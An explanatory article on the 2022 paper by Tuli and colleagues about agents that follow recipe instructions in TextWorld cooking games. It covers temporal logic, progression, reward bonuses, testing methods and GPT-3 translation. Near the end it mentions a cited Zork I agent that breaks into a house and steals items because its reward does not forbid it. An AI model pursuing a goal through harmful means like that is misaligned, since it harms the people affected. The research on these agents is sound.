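# Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games: the 2022 paper by Tuli and colleagues

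## The paper, the cooking games and temporal logic

*Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* is a 2022 machine-learning paper by Mathieu Tuli, Andrew Li, Pashootan Vaezipoor, Toryn Klassen, Scott Sanner and Sheila McIlraith, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. It concerns games in which a computer describes a scene in words and the player responds with short commands such as "go west". The descriptions often contain instructions, and the researchers wanted to know whether programs that learn to play these games follow them. They tested GATA (Graph Aided Transformer Agent), one of the best such programs at the time, and found that it scored about as well when they deleted the instructions. They then built LTL-GATA, a version of GATA that translates the instructions into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what must happen over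 time, and tracks which parts of each formula the player still has to complete. LTL-GATA scored higher than GATA and finished more of its games.

### Authorship and forerunners

The same six people presented an earlier version, *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, at a workshop of NAACL 2022, a computational linguistics conference. The full paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

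Rodrigo Toro Icarte is not an author of either version, but he co-wrote earlier work connected to the paper. He did his doctorate in Toronto under McIlraith, according to his own page. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen, Richard Valenzano and McIlraith used temporal logic to specify tasks for a learning agent. Tuli and colleagues cite that work and an older planning paper by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza for progression, the rule that rewrites a formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. Toro Icarte also co-wrote the closest forerunner of the 2022 paper, *LTL2Action* (2021), with Vaezipoor, Li and McIlraith.

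In LTL2Action, the agent receives its instruction as a temporal-logic formula and has to act so as to make the formula true. Vaezipoor and colleagues used sets of up to 10<sup>39</sup> different tasks, too many to practise individually, so the agent had to follow formulas it had never met in training. It handled these well, even when they were much larger than the training formulas, in environments with a fixed set of moves and in environments with continuous control.

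Tuli and colleagues kept LTL2Action's formulas and progression but changed three other things. First, LTL2Action relied on a perfect event detector, the component that decides at each step which basic statements ("the player has the carrot") are true. The 2022 agent infers these facts from the game's text with a learned model, which can be wrong. Second, the agent sees only a description of the room it is in, while LTL2Action's agent saw the whole state of its world. Third, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reads the formula as a line of text, where LTL2Action used a network designed for graphs.

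The first two changes make the problem harder, and Tuli and colleagues could have avoided at least one of them. TextWorld, the software that runs the games, can provide the true state of any game it generates. An agent given that state would have a perfect detector, but it would no longer learn about its world by reading.

### A cooking game, step by step

Microsoft researchers built TextWorld to train and test agents on text-based games. Marc-Alexandre Côté and colleagues explained in *TextWorld* (2018) that users can write games by hand or have the engine generate them. Users can also control how the training games differ from the test games, to check whether an agent has learned something general or merely memorised one game. The engine is still in use. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for agents based on language models, includes TextWorld's cooking game alongside a treasure hunt and a coin-collecting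 game.

The 2022 paper uses only the cooking games, in which the player has to find a recipe in a cookbook, prepare the meal and eat it. Tuli and colleagues print the text of a game about a red potato in their *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022). It opens with "You are hungry! Let's cook a delicious meal," followed by instructions to check the cookbook in the kitchen and to enjoy the meal once it is done. The rest of the opening describes the room, which has a closed fridge, an oven, a stove, a table with a knife on it, and a counter that holds a raw red potato and the cookbook. Some sentences only add atmosphere, such as one about something scurrying past in the corner of the player's eye.

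A player who opens the cookbook learns that the recipe has one ingredient and three directions: chop the red potato, fry it, prepare the meal. The game then awards one point for each of the following:

- taking the red potato
- chopping it
- frying it
- preparing the meal
- eating the meal

That makes five points in all. The player earns nothing for reading the cookbook or for picking up the knife, although the knife is needed to chop. Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* that processing an ingredient the wrong way in these games, such as slicing a carrot that should be diced, ends the game at once. So a player who skips the cookbook loses no points for that, but then has to guess how to cut the potato, and a wrong guess forfeits every point still to come.

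An agent learns such a game by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with points as the only feedback. At each step $t$ it chooses an action and receives a reward $r_t$, here the points it has just earned. Over many games it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so as to maximise the expected discounted return

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\right].$$

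The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later points count for less. Tuli and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a point earned three steps from now is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, of a point earned now. Reading the cookbook can raise the agent's score only indirectly, through the points that the recipe helps it earn later, and the agent has to learn that link for itself.

The games are also partially observable because the text reveals only part of the true state. In the potato game, the fridge is closed, so the player cannot know what is inside. In a game with several rooms, the description covers only the current one. Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but reveals only part of it. The agent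 needs some form of memory, since the recipe is no longer on the screen once the player has closed the book and moved on, and a policy that looks only at the latest text will often fail.

Tuli and colleagues removed one difficulty by having the game give the agent a list of permitted commands at each step, so the agent picks a command instead of composing one word by word. The list is short, averaging about twelve commands in the one-room games that Adhikari and colleagues measured and about seven in their nine-room games.

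In the 2022 paper, Tuli and colleagues use the four levels of difficulty they had already set out in the workshop version. Every recipe at these levels has a single ingredient.

| Level | Rooms | What the player must do to the ingredient | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | take it | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | take it and cut it | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | take it, cut it and cook it | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | take it | 3 |

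Preparing and eating the meal together earn two points at every level. The potato game belongs to level 2. Level 3 has the same simple recipe as level 0, but the player may start in a corridor and have to find the kitchen. Adhikari and colleagues had also used a level 4, with more ingredients, and a level 5 that mixes the others. Tuli and colleagues dropped both because agents already got lost at level 3, and they wanted to study whether an agent follows instructions rather than whether it can find its way around. They added level 0 instead.

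### GATA and its belief graph

GATA handles the memory problem with a belief graph, a learned record of facts about the game that the agent updates as it reads. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in (potato, is, chopped) or (player, at, kitchen). Adhikari and colleagues built the agent from two parts. A graph updater takes the previous graph, the latest text and the last command, and produces a new graph. An action selector reads the graph and the text, estimates how much reward will follow each permitted command, and picks the command with the highest estimate. The researchers trained the updater first, on a separate collection of games, and froze it before the action selector began to learn from points.

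There are two versions of this memory. The original stores the graph as a table of numbers between −1 and 1. Each number gives the strength of one possible fact, which links two of 99 entities through one of 10 relations. The other version, GATA-GTP, keeps a list of facts and edits it with two operations, add and delete. When the player takes the potato from the counter, for example, the updater should delete the fact that the potato is on the counter and add the fact that the player has it. The updater's training data include the true graphs of the practice games, which TextWorld provides, but during play it uses only the text.

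LTL-GATA uses the version with the list, a natural choice because a logical formula needs facts that are either true or false. The version with the number table did better in the original tests, though. At its best, it improved scores by an average of 24.2 percent over an agent that read only the text, compared with 14.9 percent for the best version with the list. Adhikari and colleagues suspected that errors build up in the list from step to step. An agent that received the true graph at every step improved by 81.6 percent, so a more accurate memory could raise scores a lot.

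### Linear temporal logic

A belief graph records how things stand at one moment, but an instruction usually covers a stretch of time. It may require an agent to do something next, do it at some point, or never do it. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a tool for verifying reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to their surroundings. LTL is useful for instructions because every formula has an exact truth condition, so a program can check whether an agent has done what the formula requires.

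The smallest formulas are basic statements, each of which is true or false at any given step. In the notation of the 2022 paper, `red-potato-in-player` means that the player has the red potato. Tuli and colleagues build larger formulas with four operators: NOT ($\neg$), AND ($\wedge$), NEXT ($\bigcirc$) and UNTIL ($\mathsf{U}$). Every basic statement $p$ is a formula, and if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are $\bigcirc\varphi$, $\neg\varphi$, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ and $\varphi\wedge\psi$, which means the operators can nest.

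Whether a formula is true depends on a whole run of the game. Let $\sigma_i$ be the set of basic statements that are true at step $i$, and let $\sigma=\langle\sigma_0,\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots\rangle$ be the run. The notation $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ of that run. Suppose the potato game begins like this:

| Step | What the player has just done | Basic statements that become true |
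|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | none |
| 1 | examined the cookbook | `cookbook-is-examined` |
| 2 | taken the potato | `red-potato-in-player` |
| 3 | taken the knife | `knife-in-player` |
| 4 | chopped the potato | `red-potato-is-chopped` |

Each statement stays true for the rest of the table once it has become true. The truth conditions are then as follows.

- A basic statement $p$ is true at step $i$ if it belongs to that step's set: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models p$ iff $p\in\sigma_i$. So `red-potato-in-player` is false at step 0 and true at step 2.
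- NOT $\varphi$ is true exactly when $\varphi$ is not: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\neg\varphi$ iff $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\not\models\varphi$. At step 0, `NOT red-potato-in-player` is true.
- $\varphi$ AND $\psi$ is true when both parts are: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\varphi\wedge\psi$ iff $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\varphi$ and $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\psi$. The formula `red-potato-in-player AND knife-in-player` first becomes true at step 3.
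- NEXT $\varphi$ is true when $\varphi$ is true one step later: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\bigcirc\varphi$ iff $\langle\sigma,i+1\rangle\models\varphi$. `NEXT cookbook-is-examined` is true at step 0. If the player had taken the potato first and read the book second, it would be false there.
- $\varphi$ UNTIL $\psi$ is true when $\psi$ is true now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that one: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ iff there is a $j\geq i$ with $\langle\sigma,j\rangle\models\psi$, and $\langle\sigma,k\rangle\models\varphi$ for all $k$ with $i\leq k<j$. At step 0, `(NOT red-potato-is-chopped) UNTIL knife-in-player` is true, because the potato stays whole through steps 0, 1 and 2 and the player has the knife at step 3.

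UNTIL is stricter than the English word because its second part must eventually become true. If the player never picked up the knife, the last formula would be false, even if the potato stayed whole forever. UNTIL is also looser, because the first part can change or stay the same once the second has become true.

Two more operators can be defined from these. EVENTUALLY $\varphi$, with the symbol $\Diamond$, is short for "true UNTIL $\varphi$", where "true" stands for a statement that holds at every step. The first half of the UNTIL condition then always holds, so $\varphi$ only has to be true now or later: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\Diamond\varphi$ iff $\langle\sigma,j\rangle\models\varphi$ for some $j\geq i$. `EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-chopped` is true at step 0 because the potato is chopped at step 4. ALWAYS $\varphi$, with the symbol $\Box$, is short for NOT EVENTUALLY NOT $\varphi$.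 It is true when $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step: $\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\Box\varphi$ iff $\langle\sigma,j\rangle\models\varphi$ for all $j\geq i$. In this example, the player would want `ALWAYS NOT red-potato-is-diced` to be true, since the wrong cut ends the game.

The operators also specify whether the order of steps matters, which a written recipe can leave vague. `(EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-chopped) AND (EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-fried)` is true whether the player chops or fries the potato first. Adding `(NOT red-potato-is-fried) UNTIL red-potato-is-chopped` requires the player to chop it before frying it.

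The definitions above assume a run that never ends, but a cooking game stops after a limited number of steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by using only co-safe formulas, those whose truth a finite run can guarantee. `EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-chopped` is co-safe because once the potato is chopped, nothing that happens later can make the formula false. `ALWAYS NOT red-potato-is-diced` is not co-safe because the potato could still be diced at the next step, however long the run has lasted. The instructions in the 2022 paper contain only NEXT, EVENTUALLY and AND, so they are all co-safe, and an agent can satisfy each of them before its game ends.

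## How to test whether an agent follows its instructions

An agent can earn points in a cooking game without following the instructions, so a good score alone doesn't show that it reads them. Tuli and colleagues therefore recorded whether GATA opened the cookbook, and then varied how much of the instructions it received. They ran these tests at level 1, where the player has to cut the ingredient, and level 2, where the player also has to cook it. They trained agents on either 20 or 100 games and tested them on 20 new ones.

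### Count how often the agent opens the cookbook

GATA opened the cookbook in at most 3 of the 20 test games, whatever the level and the number of training games. In the others, it never saw the recipe and had to guess how to prepare the ingredient. It could not have learned the recipe in training, because Adhikari and colleagues gave every game its own recipe.

An agent that never reads the recipe but otherwise plays perfectly can still earn a substantial share of the points by guessing. At level 1 it earns a point for taking the ingredient, then picks one of three cuts (chop, slice or dice) at random. A wrong cut ends the game, and a right one leads to the three remaining points. On average it earns $1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3=2$ of the 4 points and finishes a third of its games. At level 2 it also has to guess whether to fry or roast. If those are the only options, it earns an average of $1+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{6}\times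 3\approx 1.83$ of 5 points, a score of 0.37, and finishes one game in six.

Counting how often an agent opens the cookbook can reveal that it isn't following the recipe, since it can't follow a recipe it hasn't seen. But a high count doesn't prove that the agent follows the recipe, because it might open the book every time and not use it.

The count also does not explain why GATA skips the book. A likely cause is that reading earns no points. Tuli and colleagues found that their own agent, LTL-GATA, also stopped reading the cookbook when they removed both its bonus for completing instructions and the rule that ends the game when the agent violates one. So skipping the book is not unique to GATA's design.

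### Train the agent without the instructions

Next, Tuli and colleagues trained a GATA agent on games from which they had deleted the prompt to check the cookbook, the recipe inside it, and the hint to take a knife, which appears when a player tries to cut something without one. The deletions also kept facts about goals, such as (apple, needs, cut), out of the belief graph. Points and success rate barely changed at either level, with either training set.

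It matters that Tuli and colleagues retrained the agent without the instructions. If researchers delete text only at test time, an agent may fail simply because its input looks unfamiliar, even if it never used that text. An agent trained without the instructions has had time to adapt, so comparing its score with the usual one shows whether the agent needs them to perform as well.

However, this test is weak on its own. Deleting the recipe makes no difference in a game where the agent would not have opened the cookbook. That was the case in at least 17 of the 20 test games, so the result mostly repeats the cookbook count. Every normal game also began with a prompt to check the cookbook, and the result shows that GATA gained little from that prompt.

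A deletion test can also show little change because the rest of the input reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that chooses a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Trained without the instructions, the model succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts, against 47.8 percent with them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could determine what to do from the image. That explanation fits GATA less well, because seeing a raw potato on a counter doesn't reveal whether to chop or dice it.

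In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) scrambled the text of games instead of deleting it. They replaced every description and command with a fixed random code, so that two sentences differing by one word no longer looked alike. Across 12 adventure games, their agent averaged 25 percent of the available points with the codes and 21 percent with the real text. When they cut the descriptions down to the name of the location, the average fell to 12 percent. The agent evidently needed to tell situations apart but could score just as well without understanding the text.

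That agent was trained and tested on the same game, so it could memorise which command brought a reward in each situation. Yao and colleagues recommended testing on unseen games, as Adhikari and colleagues had done with GATA.

Codes have limits even on a single game. If two situations differ only in whether a window is open, their codes look unrelated, and the agent has to learn each one from scratch. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) built an agent that used both codes and a text reader. It averaged 36 percent on six games, and 21 percent without the text reader.

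### Make the agent read the recipe

To test whether GATA would follow a recipe if it opened the cookbook, Tuli and colleagues forced it to examine the cookbook on the first step of every game. This added facts like (apple, needs, cut) to its belief graph, but GATA did not improve. Their conference poster shows that, among agents trained on 100 games, performance was about the same for the normal version, the version without instructions, and the version with forced reading.

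This resolves most of the ambiguity left by the deletion test, because missing information can no longer explain the result. Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers applied the rule during training too, so the agent had 100,000 games in which to connect the recipe with the points.

It is unclear where the information gets lost. After the first step, the agent's only record of the recipe is its belief graph. Tuli and colleagues call the graph highly accurate and conclude that GATA fails to attend to the goals stored there. That is plausible, but they do not measure how well the graph records recipe instructions. If it stored only (apple, needs, cut), the agent would still have to guess between slicing and dicing.

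### Swap the instruction for a different one

A more direct test is to change what the instruction asks for and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In a cooking game, the recipe could call for a diced potato when the game requires a chopped one. An agent that follows instructions would dice the potato and lose. Tuli and colleagues tried deleting the recipe and tried forcing the agent to read it, but they did not try changing what it asked for.

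In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues tested whether robot models follow instructions by removing the instructions and then changing them. With a blank instruction, one model did about as well as before on a set of tasks involving different objects, and clearly worse only on long tasks. The model might still have been able to follow an instruction when it got one, so they changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot model given a meaningless string such as "xxx" still went to pick up the salad dressing it had learned to pick up in that scene.

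More recent robot models respond more to the wording of their instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success for all four models tested, while changing a noun usually had a smaller effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) examined the internal computations of two models and found strong reactions to empty instructions and to words for directions. The models reacted little to rephrasing, as they should, but they also reacted too little to the names of absent objects.

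For agents built on language models, the closest evidence concerns advice rather than instructions. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reuse experience from earlier tasks, either as full records of past attempts or as short written lessons. They tested 13 language models in 9 environments, including household tasks and websites. On most tasks, performance dropped when they emptied the records or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with strings of symbols usually made little difference. The pattern held for recent large models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

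Zhao and colleagues found that deletion tests can mislead. In a system that supplied only written lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but filling the same space with symbols hardly lowered it. A researcher who had only deleted the lessons would have concluded that the agents used their content. Zhao and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to vague lessons, partly to the models' focus on the current attempt, and partly to tasks that the models could solve from general knowledge. Some of this neglect may be sensible, since an agent that has to follow a recipe is still free to ignore poor advice.

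Language models depend on text that describes the state of a game. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), removing the list of legal moves from a model's tic-tac-toe prompt cut its average return from 0.75 to 0.45. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Gemini and GPT-5.5 each scored about 15 percentage points lower on Chinese chess endgames without the commands for viewing the board and trying out moves. When they kept the commands but no longer received the board with every message, Gemini's score fell 13.3 points and GPT-5.5's fell 4.8, a drop small enough to be chance. Using a board description is a different skill from obeying an instruction, so a model could pass these tests and still ignore instructions such as a recipe.

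### Count finished games as well as points

Adhikari and colleagues evaluated GATA only by the points it scored. Tuli and colleagues also report the success rate, the share of games in which the agent completes the recipe and eats the meal.

Suppose an agent at level 2 takes the potato and chops it correctly, but then roasts it when the recipe says to fry it, earning 2 of 5 points. If it does this in every game, its points score is 0.4, but its success rate is zero because it never produces a meal. An agent that finishes two games in five and earns nothing in the rest would have the same points score and a success rate of 40 percent.

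A finished game earns every available point, so the success rate cannot be higher than the points score. Dividing the success rate by the points score gives the share of the agent's points that came from finished games.

GATA earned almost 0.4 of the points at level 2. With its original code, its success rate was near zero, so nearly all those points came from games in which it never finished the meal. With corrected code, its success rate was about 60 percent of its points score, so a points score of 0.4 would mean finishing roughly one game in four. The guessing agent described earlier would score 0.37 and finish one game in six. The comparison is rough, but guessing could account for much of what GATA achieved.

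The success rate cannot replace the other tests, because an agent that guesses finishes some games by luck, without reading the recipe.

### Check the baseline's code

The difference between the original and the corrected GATA comes from two programming errors, which Tuli and colleagues describe in their supplement. Both affect how GATA learns $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the reward that will follow command $a$ in situation $s$. During training, it adjusts this estimate towards a target, which consists of the points it has just earned plus the discounted estimate for the next situation:

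$$Y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\arg\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a;\theta_t);\theta'_t\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the current settings of the network, which picks the best next command, and $\theta'_t$ for the settings of a separate copy, which estimates that command's value. This arrangement, called double Q-learning, helps keep the estimates from being too high.

The original code added the next reward, $r_{t+1}$, to the target, which counted it twice because the estimate for the next situation already includes it. For example, preparing the meal earns one point and lets the player earn another by eating it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for preparing it should be $1+0.9=1.9$, but the extra term raises it to 2.9.

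The other error was in how the code handled the last step of a game. No situation follows that step, so the target should be $r_t$ alone, but the code didn't mask out the missing situation and added an estimate for it. The code also rarely sampled final steps from stored experience during training. In the cooking games, final steps include eating the meal and making a wrong cut. A wrong cut should have a target of zero, but the added estimate could make it look worthwhile. This may be why the original GATA collected points early in a game and rarely finished.

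Correcting the errors in GATA's code improved its performance considerably. Tuli and colleagues used the corrected version in their instruction tests, so the errors cannot explain why GATA ignored the recipe. The correction also made the comparison with LTL-GATA fairer, because LTL-GATA could otherwise have looked better just because its code didn't have those errors.

### When an unfinished task is worse than none

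Tuli and colleagues give a safety reason for measuring completion. They argue that helping a person half-way across a street, or starting a medical operation and not finishing it, may be worse than doing nothing. They had mentioned in the workshop version that partial completion can be unsafe, and they added the street example in the NeurIPS paper.

Whether the argument holds depends on the state the agent leaves things in. In both examples, the halfway point is more dangerous than the start, and the person may have no easy way back. But a robot that delivers half its food parcels has still fed some people, and a colleague can finish a half-written report. The cooking games do not penalise unfinished work either, because the player keeps the points already earned. The games can therefore measure how often an agent leaves a task unfinished, but not how much harm that does.

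A small calculation helps to separate the cases. Let finishing a task bring a benefit $B$, let stopping part-way cause a harm $H$, and let not starting count as zero. If the agent finishes with probability $p$, starting is worthwhile on average only when

$$pB>(1-p)H,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{H}{B+H}.$$

For starting to be worthwhile, the agent has to finish more than half the time if the harm is as large as the benefit, and more than 90 percent of the time if the harm is nine times as large. An agent that finishes 24 percent of its tasks should start only when the harm is less than about a third of the benefit. One reason to report the success rate is that, unlike the points score, it estimates $p$ for an agent that always starts.

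However, the success rate also does not distinguish an agent that declines to start a task from one that stops partway through, since both score zero. For tasks of this kind, researchers would also need to report how often an agent starts but doesn't finish.

An agent can also finish its task in a harmful way. In their supplement, Tuli and colleagues cite an agent in the adventure game Zork I that breaks into a house and steals the items it needs, because nothing in its reward discourages this.

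## How to translate instructions into formulas and track progress

LTL-GATA turns each written instruction into a formula once and then tracks the formula instead of the sentence. Tuli and colleagues wrote a small program by hand to do this translation for the cooking games, whose instructions always follow the same pattern. The program produces formulas only when the game starts and when the player reads the cookbook.

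### Write the instructions as formulas

The program produces three kinds of formula:

- `EVENTUALLY player-at-kitchen` tells the agent to get to the kitchen. Only level 3 uses it, because the other levels have a single room. It names the destination but gives no help in finding it.
- `NEXT cookbook-is-examined` tells the agent to read the cookbook with its next command.
- The recipe becomes a series of EVENTUALLY statements joined by AND: $(\Diamond p_1)\wedge(\Diamond p_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(\Diamond p_n)$, where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the facts that the recipe requires.

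Tuli and colleagues write the potato game's recipe as five EVENTUALLY statements. At some point, the player must have the potato, the potato must be chopped, it must be fried, the player must have the meal (`meal-in-player`), and the meal must be eaten (`meal-is-consumed`). The fourth statement represents preparing the meal, because the player has the meal as soon as it is ready. The cookbook never mentions eating, but the researchers include it in the recipe.

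The recipe formula doesn't specify the order of the steps, so the agent may complete them in any order the game allows. For example, the game doesn't let the agent eat a meal before preparing it. The formula also omits intermediate steps such as taking the knife or opening the fridge. The cookbook doesn't mention those either, so a translator would need to know how the kitchen works to list them. LTL-GATA has to learn these steps by trial and error.

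The cookbook formula is stricter than the English instruction in the game's opening text, which is to check the cookbook and has no deadline. The formula uses NEXT, so the agent has exactly one chance to obey. `EVENTUALLY cookbook-is-examined` would be a closer translation.

### Rewrite the formula after each step

Progression takes a formula and the set $\sigma_i$ of basic statements that are true at step $i$, and returns what still has to hold from step $i+1$ onwards. Its standard rules follow the structure of the formula and use one more operator, OR ($\vee$), which is true when at least one of its parts is true.

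- A basic statement gets its answer at once: $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,p)$ is true if $p\in\sigma_i$ and false otherwise.
- NOT passes through: $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\neg\varphi)=\neg\,\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi)$.
- AND splits into its parts: $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi\wedge\psi)=\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi)\wedge\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\psi)$.
- NEXT drops away, because the next step is about to arrive: $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\bigcirc\varphi)=\varphi$.
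- UNTIL either finishes now or continues: $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)=\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\psi)\vee\big(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi)\wedge(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\big)$.

Since EVENTUALLY $\varphi$ is short for "true UNTIL $\varphi$", its rule follows from the last one:

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\Diamond\varphi)=\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi)\vee\Diamond\varphi.$$

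For a basic statement $p$, progressing $\Diamond p$ gives "true" if $p$ holds now and leaves $\Diamond p$ unchanged otherwise. The usual simplifications apply after each rewriting, so "true AND $\varphi$" becomes $\varphi$, and "false AND $\varphi$" becomes false.

The rewriting loses nothing. A formula is true at step $i$ of a run exactly when its progressed version is true at step $i+1$:

$$\langle\sigma,i\rangle\models\varphi\ \text{ iff }\ \langle\sigma,i+1\rangle\models\mathrm{prog}(\sigma_i,\varphi).$$

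The agent can therefore discard the earlier steps and keep only the current formula. Tuli and colleagues rewrite the formulas with an existing program called Spot. They also point out that people can read the remaining formula to see where an agent has gone wrong, and could then revise the instruction.

### Reward completed instructions

Tuli and colleagues add a bonus or a penalty to the points $r_t$ that the game awards at step $t$. If $\varphi_t$ is the formula that remains after progression at that step, the agent receives $r_t+b_t$, where

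$$b_t=\begin{cases}+1&\text{when }\varphi_t=\text{true}\\-1&\text{when }\varphi_t=\text{false}\\0&\text{as long as something remains to be done.}\end{cases}$$

If a formula becomes false, the episode also ends there, even if the game itself would have continued.

The table applies these rules to the potato game. It shortens the names of the statements, so "chopped" stands for `red-potato-is-chopped`.

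| Step | Command | Formula that remains | Game points | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | examined | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | examine the cookbook | first instruction true; the recipe arrives: ◇taken ∧ ◇chopped ∧ ◇fried ∧ ◇prepared ∧ ◇eaten | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | take the potato | ◇chopped ∧ ◇fried ∧ ◇prepared ∧ ◇eaten | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | take the knife | ◇chopped ∧ ◇fried ∧ ◇prepared ∧ ◇eaten | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | chop the potato | ◇fried ∧ ◇prepared ∧ ◇eaten | 1 | 0 |
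| 5 | fry the potato | ◇prepared ∧ ◇eaten | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | prepare the meal | ◇eaten | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | eat the meal | true | 1 | 1 |

At step 0 the formula is `NEXT cookbook-is-examined`. Progression removes the NEXT, so `cookbook-is-examined` has to be true at step 1. Over the whole game, the agent earns five game points and two bonuses, for a total of 7. At level 3 it can earn a third bonus for reaching the kitchen.

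The agent earns bonuses for two commands that matter for following instructions. Reading the cookbook, which the game does not reward, earns 1 immediately. Eating the meal earns 2 instead of 1 because it completes the last part of the recipe formula. The agent gets no bonus for completing single parts of the recipe, since the formula becomes true only when the last part does.

If the agent takes the potato first, the game awards a point, but `cookbook-is-examined` is false at step 1, so the formula becomes false. The episode ends with a penalty that cancels the point, leaving a total of 0. If the agent opens the fridge first, it ends with −1. It can only finish above zero if its first command is to read the cookbook.

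### Treat the recipe as a checklist

The rules imply that progression can never make the recipe formula false, although this is an inference and not a result from the paper. An EVENTUALLY statement about a basic fact either becomes true or stays as it was, so several of them joined by AND can't become false. The kitchen formula can't become false either. An agent can violate only the instruction to read the cookbook, and only once.

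The recipe formula therefore works as a checklist whose items disappear as the agent completes them. If the agent dices the potato instead of chopping it, the game ends, but the formula still contains `EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-chopped`. The agent can no longer satisfy this condition, but progression doesn't make it false because its rules don't encode how cooking works. The agent loses the points it could still have earned, with no extra penalty for disobeying the recipe.

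An ordinary list with items crossed off would do the same job. The experiments can show that it helps an agent to know what remains to be done, but they don't test whether it can follow instructions that need more of temporal logic. On their conference poster, Tuli and colleagues give examples of such instructions:

- ordered: $\Diamond(\text{red-potato-in-player}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{red-potato-is-chopped})$, for getting the potato and then chopping it
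- either-or: $\Diamond\,\text{red-potato-is-fried}\vee\Diamond\,\text{red-potato-is-baked}$
- safety: $\Diamond\,\text{red-potato-in-player}\wedge\Box\neg\,\text{knife-in-player}$, for getting the potato while not holding the knife

The reported experiments use none of these examples. Two of them show how easily a formula can differ from the English instruction. The ordered formula would be true even if the player chopped the potato on the counter and picked it up afterwards, because the potato stays chopped. Ruling that out requires an UNTIL formula. The safety formula bans the knife for the entire game, but the English instruction bans it only while the player gets the potato.

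Because the safety formula is not co-safe, it would also cause problems with the reward. Taking the knife would trigger the penalty, but an agent that got the potato and left the knife alone would never receive the completion bonus. To use such instructions, researchers would have to change the reward, for example by giving the bonus when a game ends without a violation.

### Translate without a hand-written program

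The translator is the method's first weak point. As Tuli and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on knowledge of one kind of game, so a different kind would need a different program. A translation error would also persist, because the program generates each formula once and progression then only rewrites that formula.

To see whether a general language model could do the translation, Tuli and colleagues gave GPT-3 six examples of game text with their formulas, then a new text to translate. They tested two versions of the model on 234 texts. Da Vinci, the most powerful version, got 93.2 percent exactly right. Another 5.6 percent were right except for brackets and spaces, and three texts (1.3 percent) were wrong. Ada, the fastest version, got every one wrong. It often made up statements, such as `banana_is_frozen` for a recipe that called for a fried banana.

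Da Vinci handled words that were not in its examples, such as "grilled" and "carrot". It also handled recipes much longer than those in the main experiments, including one with three ingredients that needed ten EVENTUALLY statements. But the cookbook texts all follow one template, so the model mostly had to fit new words into a pattern from its examples. Language models have become far more capable since GPT-3, so the trial is now of historical interest.

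The example formulas in the prompt also differ from the ones LTL-GATA uses. All six end with `meal_in_player` and leave out eating. A model that copies this pattern produces a formula that becomes true when the meal is ready. The agent would then collect its bonus one step early, and only the game's own point would reward eating. A formula can therefore match the reference exactly without covering the whole task.

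Recipes written by people are harder to translate. *Cook2LTL* (Mavrogiannis, Mavrogiannis and Aloimonos, 2023) describes a system that converts recipes from the internet into formulas for a kitchen robot. People who write such recipes often leave out words or whole steps. They may include eggs without telling the reader to crack them, or write "cook for five minutes" without saying what to cook.

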